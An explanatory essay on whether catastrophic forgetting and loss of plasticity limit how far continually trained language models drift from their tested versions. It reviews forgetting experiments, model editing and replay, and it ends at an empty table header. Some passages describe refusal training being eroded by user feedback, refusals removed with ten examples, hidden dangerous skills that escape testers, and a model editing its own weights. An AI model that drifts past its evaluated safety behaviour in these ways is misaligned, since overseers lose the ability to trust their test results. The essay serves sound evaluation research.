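# Whether forgetting and loss of plasticity limit how far continually trained models can drift

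## What drift is, and the argument that it is limited

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers of the leading models normally stop adjusting the weights before release, and safety testers examine that fixed version. Many researchers would like models to keep learning from the work they do after release, which is called continual learning. Such a model could become different from the version that the testers examined, in what it can do or in how it tends to behave. This difference is called drift.

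Some argue that drift must stay small because neural networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, long training reduces their ability to learn at all, and any single copy of a model sees little data. Each claim has some support. Whether the claims hold for large language models, and whether together they are reassuring, depends on a few distinctions that are easy to miss.

### How training changes the weights

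A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another (Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's guide to the subject). The weights start out random. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next.

Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. For next-word prediction the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 on that word; at 0.5 the loss falls to 0.69. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

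new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

Here L is the loss on the current batch of examples. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size. Each step changes the model's behaviour very slightly, and training takes an enormous number of steps.

The only examples the formula uses are those in the current batch. A step that improves the model on those examples can make it worse on earlier ones, and the procedure cannot correct the damage unless someone puts the earlier data back into the batch.

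Developers apply such steps in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as exemplary answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and the gradient steps make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach a model to hold a conversation, solve problems and refuse harmful requests.

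All the stages write to the same weights. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Oxford researcher Fazl Barez argues that because a network does not store its safety training separately, later learning can overwrite the habit of refusing along with anything else.

### What a test at release covers

Barez describes the current practice as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A testing body tests a model M and reports on it, and the public then uses M. If the weights keep changing, the public uses M′, then M″, and so on, while the report still describes M.

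Barez gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant. At release it refuses to write malicious software and knows only a limited amount about exploiting security flaws. Over six months it learns from its users, including security researchers who discuss such flaws for good reasons, and picks up their knowledge. Other users, most of them legitimate, object when it refuses a request. Because the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it comes to refuse less often. Its original test results for both ability and refusal are now out of date, even though nobody attacked it. Barez reports no measurements, but every step is an ordinary consequence of training on feedback.

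A test result shows how one set of weights responded to one set of inputs. Applying it after the weights change means predicting that similar weights will respond in much the same way, which may well be true. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators already test some altered models, including fine-tuned variants and versions without the training that makes a model harmless. These tests give some idea of what a single deliberate change can do, but they are a weaker guide to the effects of thousands of small changes that nobody chose.

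### Three levels of continual learning

A deployed system can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify the possibilities by where the adaptation is located.

At the first level, the system adapts within its context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. What a user wrote ten turns ago affects the next answer, but the effect disappears when the session ends. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gives an example in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad. After he rewrites a few paragraphs and explains his changes, its suggestions become good, but the next session starts without that feedback.

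The second level adds an external store that survives from one session to the next. Examples include chatbot memory features, notes that a coding agent keeps for itself, and databases that a system searches before answering. Patel doubts that written notes can hold much practical skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next student a page of instructions.

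Only the third level involves online updates, which are changes to the weights in response to experience after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a developer issues and fine-tuning that a user orders, because neither happens continuously or by itself. A single system can combine all three levels.

They express the common structure as a probability distribution p(· | z, x), from which the system draws its answer to an input x. Here z is the system's internal state, which includes its context, its stored notes and its weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so a question has the same distribution of answers no matter who asks it or when. In a continual learner z depends on everything that has happened to that copy, so two copies that were identical at release diverge.

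Where a change is stored affects how easily it can be undone and whether the argument about limits applies to it. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but, as Barez points out, nobody knows a reliable way to remove harmful patterns from the weights. Forgetting and loss of plasticity are effects of training on weights, so they don't limit what a system gains from a longer context or better notes.

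### Kinds of drift

A system's internal state is far too large to compare directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the system by a behavioural profile of its capabilities and propensities. Capabilities are what it can do, such as how many steps ahead it can plan or how well it can help with a chemical synthesis. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses, whether it is honest and how it treats a user. The profile excludes particular facts the system has picked up, such as a password or a customer's billing record, and the tools and permissions people have given it. A copy that has memorised a password can open something it couldn't before, but it is no more capable in the general sense.

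Capability and propensity can change separately. A model may become more willing to help with a dangerous task without becoming more skilled at it. Harmful behaviour requires both skill and willingness, and models often pass published safety tests because they are unwilling to help.

A ceiling on growth also differs from a slow rate of growth. Suppose a copy gains one unit of some skill in its first month of use, and each later month brings nine tenths of the previous month's gain. The total, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, never exceeds 10, so this copy's growth has a ceiling. Now suppose a second copy gains 1/n units in month n. After ten years it has gained only about 5.4 units, while the first has almost reached its limit. But the second copy's total has no ceiling, and it will pass 10 after roughly a thousand years.

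For someone deciding whether a year-old test result still holds, how fast the model drifted over that year matters more than whether drift has a limit. If drift is slow, the result stays useful for a while, but eventually the model needs to be tested again. A ceiling on capability would make repeated capability tests unnecessary if it were close to the model's level at release, but that would need separate evidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues list among the open questions whether a system's capabilities and propensities can grow indefinitely and, if not, what the extremes would be.

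Finally, updates differ in whose experience they use. An instance is one deployed copy of a model, serving one user or one organisation. Its weights might change only in response to its own history, or the developer might train one shared set of weights on data from many instances, which is a pooled update. Pacchiardi and colleagues allow for both. A pooled update can draw on far more experience, since ten thousand instances accumulate as much working time in one day as a single instance would in 27 years.

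### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for limited drift runs as follows.

1. Each online update that teaches something new damages something old, so gains do not add up.
2. Long training wears down a network's ability to learn, so later updates achieve less than earlier ones.
3. One instance meets too little data in its working life to gain much from it.
4. General capability is what makes a model dangerous.

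If this argument is right, a released model stays close to the level testers measured, even if its weights never stop changing, so the test at release remains a fair guide to how dangerous the model is.

This argument is a reconstruction. No single author appears to have set out all four premises together, and people who hold one of them often draw a different conclusion from it. *Teaching AI to learn* gives a strong version of the premise about damage, in which new learning overwrites old, and treats it as an obstacle to building better systems. Barez accepts the same premise but sees it as a danger, because the network may forget its safety training. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a point related to the premise about data in a comment under Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thinks current models learn less than people do from each piece of experience and are poor at judging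 whether they have done something well, but he regards both as matters of degree and thinks models are improving at them.

The three premises support different limits on drift. Forgetting would produce a ceiling if the losses from each update came to match the gains. A decline in the ability to learn might produce a ceiling or merely a slowdown, depending on how steep it is, as the two imaginary copies above show. Scarcity of data can only make drift grow slowly, and only for an instance that learns alone, because a pooled update removes the scarcity. None of these premises depends on the others. If developers cured forgetting, a lone instance would still have little to learn from, and if they pooled the data, forgetting would still be an obstacle.

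The claim about danger usually goes unstated. The argument doesn't need it to conclude that capability stays the same, but does need it to conclude from this that the release test still informs us about risk. Premise 1 is also in tension with the result it is meant to support, because a model that has lost some old skills and gained some new ones may have the same average score as before and still differ in every respect that a tester cares about. Pacchiardi and colleagues call one form of this unbalanced specialisation, in which a system becomes proficient in one field at the expense of others. If that field is breaking into computers, an unchanged average does not show that the risk is unchanged.

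### Who expects continual learning to stay hard

The public debate is about when models will learn on the job as well as people do, which is a related but separate question. Patel set out the pessimistic side on 2 June 2025, in the essay already mentioned. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and said he saw no obvious way to give current language models this ability. He gave even odds that an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human by 2032. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on 2 December 2025, he expected developers to release something they would call continual learning during 2026, but thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years.

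Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast on 25 November 2025 that humans rely on continual learning, while current models rely on a huge stock of knowledge. He described a superintelligence as something like a very gifted fifteen-year-old. It would know little when deployed but could then learn any profession. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away, and said nobody yet knows how to build one.

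Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic. Transformer quotes him as saying in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". In early 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, and that most of the economic value, and perhaps all of the national security consequences, could arrive without a solution. A model can read a million words of context, which would take a person days or weeks, so reading an entire code base can replace months of settling into a job. His colleague Sholto Douglas went further, predicting, according to Transformer, that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

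Patel and Sutskever are predicting when AI will learn as well as a human, but Amodei counts longer context windows among the ways to solve the problem, so his prediction could come true without any change to a model's weights. Amodei and Sutskever also have a stake in the question, since Amodei sells models of the present kind and Sutskever founded a company on the belief that a different approach is necessary. Patel says he is not an AI researcher. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replying under Patel's June essay, gave even odds of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI systems will by then be speeding up the research. In that scenario, developers add a fine-tuning run every week and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from real use. This method is crude, but it would be enough to make tests done at release out of date.

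The pessimists do not think continual learning has a ceiling, which matters more for the question of limits. Patel thinks that continual learning is hard to achieve, but that once it exists, copies of an AI will pool what they learn across every job in the economy. That AI might then quickly amount to a superintelligence without further advances in its algorithms. In December he passed on the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could go out to do jobs and the developer could then train a central model on what they had learned. Patel did not expect the first company to pull far ahead, because he thought rivals would soon copy an early and imperfect version.

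Greenblatt cautioned that efficient learning may need a great deal of computation for each example. He estimated the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is more than three thousand lifetimes. If models could learn as much from each operation as people do, they would already be far beyond us. Present methods evidently don't allow this, but nobody in this debate claims that the limit is permanent.

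### Frozen weights in 2026

In January 2026 Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, and he thought it was still fairly far off. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights update from ordinary use. However, Barez also says that developers disclose little about how often they update their models, and a company could train on user data every few days without announcing it.

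Developers do advertise memory. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder with "active memory", which, according to the company's description in Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, carries what matters to a user across conversations. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, quotes Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, as saying that information persists for "days, weeks, months". Neither report mentions a change to the model's weights, and both descriptions fit an external store. New capability still seems to reach the public mainly in numbered versions. In early December, for example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) named GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

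Models that change their weights in use are still confined to laboratories. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, keeps the main model frozen and lets a small memory module adjust its own weights when it receives surprising input. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more radical experiment, which appeared on 16 November 2026. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, practice problems in mathematics, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. In eight reported sessions under their main protocol, the model submitted an edit three times and withdrew one five times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The work has not been peer reviewed,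 and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not test whether one gain could build on another.

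## Catastrophic forgetting: why new learning damages old

The argument's first premise is that every online update that teaches a model something new damages something old. When the damage is severe, it is called catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Simple algebra shows why this happens and what would reduce it, but how much language models forget has to be measured. Experiments have found losses ranging from almost none to more than half of what a model knew.

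### Why a step that helps the new task can hurt the old one

Suppose a model has finished learning an old task, and further training then shifts its weights by d, a list with one entry for each weight. If the shift is small, the loss on the old task rises by about

g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient of the old loss before the shift. The term g·d multiplies each weight's shift by the slope of the old loss in that weight and adds up the results. H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures, or how quickly those slopes change as the weights move. The second term is large when the old loss curves steeply upwards in the direction of d.

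A model that has fully learned the old task is at a minimum of the old loss, where every slope is zero, so the first term vanishes and the damage depends only on curvature. The old loss rises steeply in some directions and barely at all in others. Updates for the new task don't account for this difference, because the old examples are no longer in the batch.

Two weights, x and y, are enough to show the effect. Let the losses be

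old loss = ½(10x² + 0.1y²)

new loss = ½((x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

The model starts at x = 0 and y = 0, where the loss is 0 on the old task and 1 on the new task. The old task's loss is a hundred times more sensitive to x than to y. The new task's loss is equally sensitive to both and is lowest when both equal 1.

Training only on the new task moves the model in a straight line to (1, 1). The new loss falls to 0, and the old loss rises from 0 to 5.05. Moving x accounts for 5 of the 5.05.

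Suppose the model trains on both tasks together, minimising the sum of the two losses. Setting the slopes of the sum to zero gives 11x = 1 and 1.1y = 1, so the model ends at about (0.09, 0.91). The new loss falls from 1 to 0.42, while the old loss rises to only 0.08. By moving mainly y, the model makes more than half of the possible improvement on the new task with less than 2% of the damage to the old one.

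The damage also depends on how long training continues, and perfecting a new task can do a lot of harm for little gain. Halfway along the straight line to (1, 1), the new loss has fallen to 0.25 and the old loss is 1.26. The last tenth of the line lowers the new loss by just 0.01 but raises the old loss by 0.96.

Some weights in this example serve both tasks fairly well, but training on new data alone goes past them, so the forgetting does not come from a lack of capacity. The compromise still leaves a loss of 0.42 on the new task because the two tasks need different values of x, and no training method can remove that conflict while the model has only two weights. Larger networks have far more flat directions to use, although their capacity is also finite.

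### A penalty on moving important weights

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a training method on this analysis in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new loss:

new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

In this formula, wᵢ* is the value that weight i had after the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more. Once the developer has computed the Fᵢ values, training no longer needs the old data.

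The full table H would be impossible to store, because for a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 billion billion entries. Elastic weight consolidation instead keeps one importance value per weight, the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in that weight.

In the example above, the importance values are 10 for x and 0.1 for y. With λ = 1 the penalty equals the old loss, so training on the new task with the penalty ends at (0.09, 0.91), just as joint training did, but without using any old examples. In real networks the penalty only approximates the old loss, because the quadratic formula holds only near the old weights and because weights interact. For example, if the old loss were 5(x − y)², raising x and y by the same amount would do no harm, but a penalty computed one weight at a time would penalize that move as much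 as any other move of the same length.

The penalty also restrains learning. Raising λ to 10 in the example holds x at 0.01 and y at 0.5, which leaves the loss on the new task at 0.62. The restraint grows with the number of tasks, because each one adds more springs. Suppose every new task calls for y to be one unit higher than its current value, with the same curvature as before, and the developer protects all the earlier tasks. If we ignore x, y moves by 0.91, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 on successive tasks. These moves shrink roughly as 1/n, like the monthly gains of the second imaginary copy in the previous section, so learning slows down but the total change in y has no upper limit. A developer who accepts some forgetting can loosen the springs at any time.

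### How much language models forget

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 as "catastrophic interference". Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that the early studies used small models in simplified settings, and that later researchers found pretraining makes networks less prone to forgetting. We can therefore infer little from small networks that start with random weights about how much a pretrained language model will forget.

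An early test on language models nevertheless found a lot of forgetting. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open BLOOMZ models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, posing questions, explaining judgements and writing headlines. Training on each task used only that task's data.

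The largest model learned the new tasks. Its score on the explanation task, for example, rose from 51.5% to 68.7%. But its general abilities declined. Averaged over the five stages, its scores fell by 26.8% of their starting value in reading comprehension, 18.4% in factual knowledge and 13.6% in reasoning. On the social science part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, its accuracy dropped from 36.2% to 26.1%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

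This training was harsh because the tasks were narrow, the models were trained on each for three passes, and none of the training refreshed their general knowledge. Adding 10,000 general instruction examples reduced the harm. Another model, LLaMA-7B, fell from 34.7% to 26.8% on the humanities part of MMLU without them, but only to 30% with them. Luo and colleagues also tested only one task order.

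Harmon and colleagues instead studied the training that developers actually do. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of training, on about 100 tests. Because gains can hide losses in an average score, they separately counted the questions that went from right to wrong after training and those that went from wrong to right.

Lucky guesses distort such counts. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will seem to forget a quarter of them, because the first is right and the second wrong that often by chance. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model which doesn't know an answer picks one of the k options at random. The share of questions that should then move from right to wrong by luck is

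((1 − a) / (k − 1)) × (1 − b)

where a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after it. The first factor estimates the share of lucky correct answers before training, and the second is the share of wrong answers afterwards. On a four-option test where accuracy goes from 80% to 70%, luck accounts for 2% of the questions. Subtracting this share from the count leaves an estimate of real forgetting.

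After this correction, Harmon and colleagues class the forgetting from most training stages as low or moderate, meaning that it affects less than about 20% of questions. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 lose 8.2% of the questions and gain 11.0%. DeepSeek's training in step-by-step reasoning made an 8-billion-weight Llama model lose 9.3% and gain 15.4%. The losses were mostly in cultural and general knowledge, and the gains were mostly in mathematics and logic.

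Narrow training caused much more forgetting. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics, lost 28.8% of the questions and gained 4.2%. Its starting model had truly known about 54.5% of the answers, so it lost more than half of that knowledge. Some models trained on a broader mix of reasoning data lost far less. OpenThinker2, with 32 billion weights, lost 2.9% and gained 5.3%. Harmon and colleagues found that once there was plenty of data, its composition mattered more than its quantity. Models trained on very small datasets forgot little, but they also learned little outside mathematics.

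How far the weights move is a poor guide to the damage. Training on code changed the 7 billion weights of Qwen2.5-Coder by a vector 87% as long as the original weight vector. For OpenThinker, also a 7-billion-weight model, the figure was only 1.8%. Yet Qwen2.5-Coder lost 7.6% of the questions and OpenThinker lost 12.6%. The comparison is rough, because the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5 and the researchers prompted them differently. But it agrees with the formula, in which a long move along flat directions can do less harm than a short one along steep directions. An operator who monitored drift by how far the weights had moved could therefore badly misjudge the damage.

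### Whether larger models forget less

Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer reported in *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2022) that larger models forget less. If so, the first premise becomes weaker as models grow. According to Harmon and colleagues, the evidence that large pretrained networks resist forgetting came mainly from experiments on networks with up to about 100 million weights, with similar trends in language experiments.

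Luo and colleagues found the opposite. The average loss of factual knowledge rose with model size, from 9.5% at 1.1 billion weights to 10.7% at 1.7 billion, 14.6% at 3 billion and 18.4% at 7.1 billion. They attributed the larger models' greater losses to their higher starting scores, since all the models ended close to random guessing. This explanation removes much of the conflict between the findings.

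Their figures for one group of MMLU subjects support this. The smallest model fell from 30.6% to 26.0%, and the largest from 36.2% to 26.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the small model lost about 83% of its advantage over guessing and the large one about 88%, which is nearly the same. When training drives every model down to the level of guessing, the experiment can't show much about which of them resists forgetting better.

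The later measurements by Harmon and colleagues avoid this problem because their models' accuracy stayed well above the level of guessing. The table gives the share of questions that each model forgot. The figures in brackets are that share divided by the share of questions the model had truly known beforehand.

| Training | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
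| Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 | 8.5% (16.9%) | 8.2% (14.0%) | 8.0% (11.5%) | 6.7% (9.3%) |
| Further pretraining of Qwen2.5 on code | 6.8% (13.4%) | 7.6% (12.6%) | 8.0% (11.1%) | 6.4% (8.6%) |
| Instruction tuning of the code models | 13.0% (27.0%) | 10.9% (18.9%) | 8.9% (13.4%) | 8.4% (11.6%) |
| Brief reasoning training (s1.1) | not tested | 7.7% (12.4%) | 5.3% (7.4%) | 3.9% (5.2%) |

For further pretraining on code, the raw amount of forgetting rises and then falls as model size increases. But the larger models had more knowledge to lose, and the share they lost falls with size in every row. In three of the four rows, the share lost at 32 billion weights is roughly half that of the smallest model tested, or less.

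All these models belong to one family, and the largest is small by the standards of 2026, so the trend may not hold for the leading models. Being larger also doesn't prevent forgetting after narrow training. A 14-billion-weight model trained heavily on reasoning about code forgot 14.9% of the questions, a little less than the 17.7% forgotten by the 7-billion-weight version. On present evidence, larger models usually lose a smaller share of what they know, and the contrary result of 2023 arose mostly because the larger models started with higher scores and so had more to lose.

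### Thousands of small edits to one model

The training stages described so far are large, separate projects. A model that learns in use would instead go through many small updates, often without the data it was trained on before. The closest experiments to this come from model editing, in which researchers alter single facts in a model by changing a few of its weights.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested what happens when such edits accumulate. They inserted false facts, such as a new twin city for Porto, one at a time into GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). No two edits concerned the same subject, so none contradicted another. Along the way, the researchers checked whether each new edit had worked, whether earlier ones survived and whether the model could still do four ordinary language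 tasks.

Their main method, ROME, computes a change to a single layer of the network. Its edits succeeded almost every time at first, though facts about related subjects began to shift and the model slowly forgot earlier edits. After 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, the model broke down. It forgot nearly all the earlier edits, failed at the ordinary tasks and could no longer be edited. MEMIT, a related method that spreads each change over several layers, lasted about 1,400 edits.

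The edited layer had been moving away from its original state while the rest of the network stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues argue that the other layers eventually could no longer use its output. With ROME, the final collapse often came from a single edit that moved the layer about 400 times as far as a normal edit. Such an edit disabled the model even when the researchers applied it to an unedited copy, so the collapse was partly due to a defect in ROME itself. They found no such edit for MEMIT.

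For comparison, the researchers also applied ordinary fine-tuning to the same layer. Without a cap on the size of each change, the model degraded immediately. With a cap, it learned the new facts and did not collapse suddenly, but it retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time, and its performance on the ordinary tasks declined steadily. This is the closest of their tests to a simple online update, and it fits the first premise well because the model kept learning without accumulating what it learned.

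Later work has removed much of this limit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) tracks GPT2-XL through 2,000 edits and reports that the weights in the edited layer grow in overall size while the model's performance on other tasks falls. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) explain that larger weights give the edited layer more influence over the model's output, which favors the new fact at the expense of everything else the model computes. They also found that the editing methods fitted each new fact too closely. By stopping each edit earlier and restricting the growth of the weights, they could make 10,000 edits in a row without loss of performance on other tasks.

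Another method, RLEdit, stayed stable through 15,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025), while competing methods deteriorated. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates why RLEdit and a similar method, UltraEdit, remain stable over 20,000 edits. Both methods share a component that the paper calls lifelong normalisation.

For each edit, the method calculates how a layer's output would have to change to produce the new answer. Lifelong normalisation tracks the average and spread of these desired changes over all the edits so far. It subtracts the average from each new one and rescales the result. A further step then finds a way to make the edit while keeping the change to the weights small. Under certain assumptions, Ma and colleagues prove that successive weight changes become nearly perpendicular to each other and stay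 limited in size. Perpendicular changes interfere less, so later edits do little damage to earlier ones.

Without this component, performance collapsed at once. Another experiment compared a full run of edits with a run that skipped the first half, and measured success on the second half in both. The model that received all the edits did better, because the early edits improved the method's running averages and so made the later edits more accurate. If every edit used up some of the model's room for change, this model should have done worse.

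These results weaken the idea that repeated updates must wreck a model, since the limit rose from between about 100 and 1,400 edits in early 2024 to more than 20,000 two years later. It is less clear how far they apply to learning on the job. Editing inserts facts, and 20,000 new facts do not necessarily give a model a new skill. The proof assumes that every batch of edits comes from the same distribution, whereas a deployed model may do legal work one month and programming the next. It is also unclear what should count as a successful edit. In the 2024 study, researchers inserted facts as answers to questions, and about 70% of those facts failed to appear when the model completed a sentence instead. RLEdit's 15,000 edits used the same set of questions as that check.

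### Lost knowledge and unexpressed knowledge

A model that answers a question wrongly after new training may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold it in its weights but no longer produce it in response to that kind of question. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two possibilities.

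Researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and an employer's city. A new language model first learned about 100,000 of them from plain statements. It then learned to answer questions about the same 100,000, which taught it a format for answering but no new facts. Finally, it learned to answer questions about 20,000 other people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

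Within the first 150 of this last stage's 62,500 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts had survived, the researchers took the model at many points during training, briefly trained it on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. This extra training contained no facts about the people in the test, so a model that had lost those facts would have failed.

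The model's accuracy returned to nearly 100% after the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of the stage, compared with about 20% without the short course of training. Nearly all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to retrieve facts still stored in the weights, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

During the first 150 steps, the weights moved in much the same space of directions as when the model had learned to answer questions, which undid that earlier learning. Later steps moved them in quite different directions as the model learned new facts. In terms of the loss formula, training first moved the weights in a direction where the old task's loss is steep, which explains how so few steps could lower the score so much.

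Freezing the lowest layers of the network, those nearest the input, raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. The other techniques tested without stored old data, including penalties in the same family as elastic weight consolidation, reached 22% at most. Real models show similar behaviour. On TRACE, a sequence of eight language tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a task sometimes fell to zero, then recovered after training on later, different tasks. The researchers also removed a chat model's refusals with ten examples and restored them with ten.

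The controlled result comes from invented biographies and a model that the researchers trained from scratch. Some of the loss was real, since 4% of the facts did not come back. If every later batch of learning destroyed another 4% of what remained, half the facts would be gone after 17 batches. The experiment does not show whether losses accumulate at that rate, and a skill such as programming may behave differently from facts such as birthdays.

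Other evidence suggests that unexpressed knowledge is common in models that people use. Harmon and colleagues found that coding models appeared to forget far more when asked questions directly than when first shown a few worked examples. A model might answer a question about American presidents and then carry on writing code, or put the correct answer inside a program where the automatic marker missed it. They adjusted their prompts and checked their marking for this reason, but warn that even the corrected figures for forgetting may include knowledge that the models failed to express. Luo and colleagues did not retrain their models to see what would come back, so their results could reflect either kind of forgetting.

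### What this means for the first premise

If new learning really erases old knowledge, the first premise is partly supported, but it also requires losses to keep pace with gains. They did when researchers repeatedly fine-tuned one layer, where each new fact displaced an earlier one. But in many ordinary stages of training, models learned to answer more questions than they forgot how to answer. Developers chose those stages because they improve models, so the results show that gains can add up when someone selects the data carefully. Gains from a stream of data from everyday use would not be guaranteed to add up. If that data were narrow, the model might forget as much as the models specialized in mathematics and code did.

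Erasure would also leave the model different from the one testers examined. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model answered about one question in five differently, counting losses and gains together, even though its average score moved by only a few points. Some of the changes may be unrelated to the subject of the training. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, none of the five tasks concerned stereotypes, but the largest model's preference for stereotyped sentences about physical appearance fell from 75% to 64%, a welcome but unintended change.

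If the old knowledge is still in the weights, the first premise is mostly wrong. A skill that returns after brief training is still a capability, and only the model's propensity to use it has changed. New skills would then add to the old ones, and the model would be more capable than one would infer from its scores.

When testers recheck a model after months of updates, a low score on a dangerous skill could mean that the model has lost the skill, or only that it no longer shows it when asked in the usual way. Someone could bring back a hidden skill with a small amount of training, or further updates could revive it by accident, as happened with the lost tasks in TRACE. Testers can tell the two cases apart as Zheng and colleagues did, by briefly retraining the model on examples that do not contain the answers and then testing it again.

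## Replay, continued pretraining and learning from the model's own outputs

Forgetting would limit a model's growth only if nobody could prevent it, or if preventing it took more resources than the new learning was worth. Researchers know several ways to prevent most of it, often with modest extra computation. Even with these methods, the amount of information a model's weights can hold sets a firm limit.

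### Mixing old data into the new

Replay puts some of the old examples back into the batch during new training. The developer keeps a sample of the old data and builds each batch from, say, 90 new examples and 10 old ones, so that the gradient step follows both:

gradient = 0.9 × (gradient on new data) + 0.1 × (gradient on old data)

At first the old examples hardly affect the step, because the model already handles them well and the old loss is nearly flat there. As the new data pulls the weights away, the old loss gets steeper and the old examples pull them back harder, most of all in the directions where a move does the most damage. Training settles where the two pulls balance. In the earlier example with two weights, 10% replay would cut the damage to the old task from 5.05 to 1.17 and still reduce the loss on the new task from 1 to 0.14.

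Replay uses training that could have gone to new material. With a budget of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 5% replay leaves 95 billion for new text. If a model never stops learning, a fixed replay share also has to cover a growing amount of old material. After 100 equal updates, a 10% share spread evenly gives each earlier update a thousandth of the batch.

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Review* that replaying old examples evenly can waste effort on those the model still remembers and miss those it is likely to forget. They propose keeping a record for each old example and scheduling its next review, as flashcard programs do for students.

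### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining resumes next-word prediction on a new body of text, often hundreds of billions of tokens long. With that much new material, the learning rate matters as well as the data. In ordinary pretraining, developers raise the rate quickly to a peak and then lower it along half a cosine wave:

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the number of steps since the peak, and T is the number of steps from the peak to the end. The final rate is usually about a tenth of the peak. If training resumes at that rate, the updates are small and the model may learn the new text poorly. Raising the rate again speeds up learning but also increases forgetting.

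Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They pretrained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of English text, then continued training it on either 300 billion tokens from a newer English collection or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Models kept at the lowest learning rate forgot least, but they learned German less well than models on any other schedule. Models whose learning rate was raised and then lowered again did best on the new text but forgot more.

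The researchers then added replay, always keeping the total amount of training the same. The table gives the loss on each kind of text, where lower is better. Before the update, the loss on the old English text was 2.17.

| Old text in the mix | Old English, after new English | New English | Old English, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
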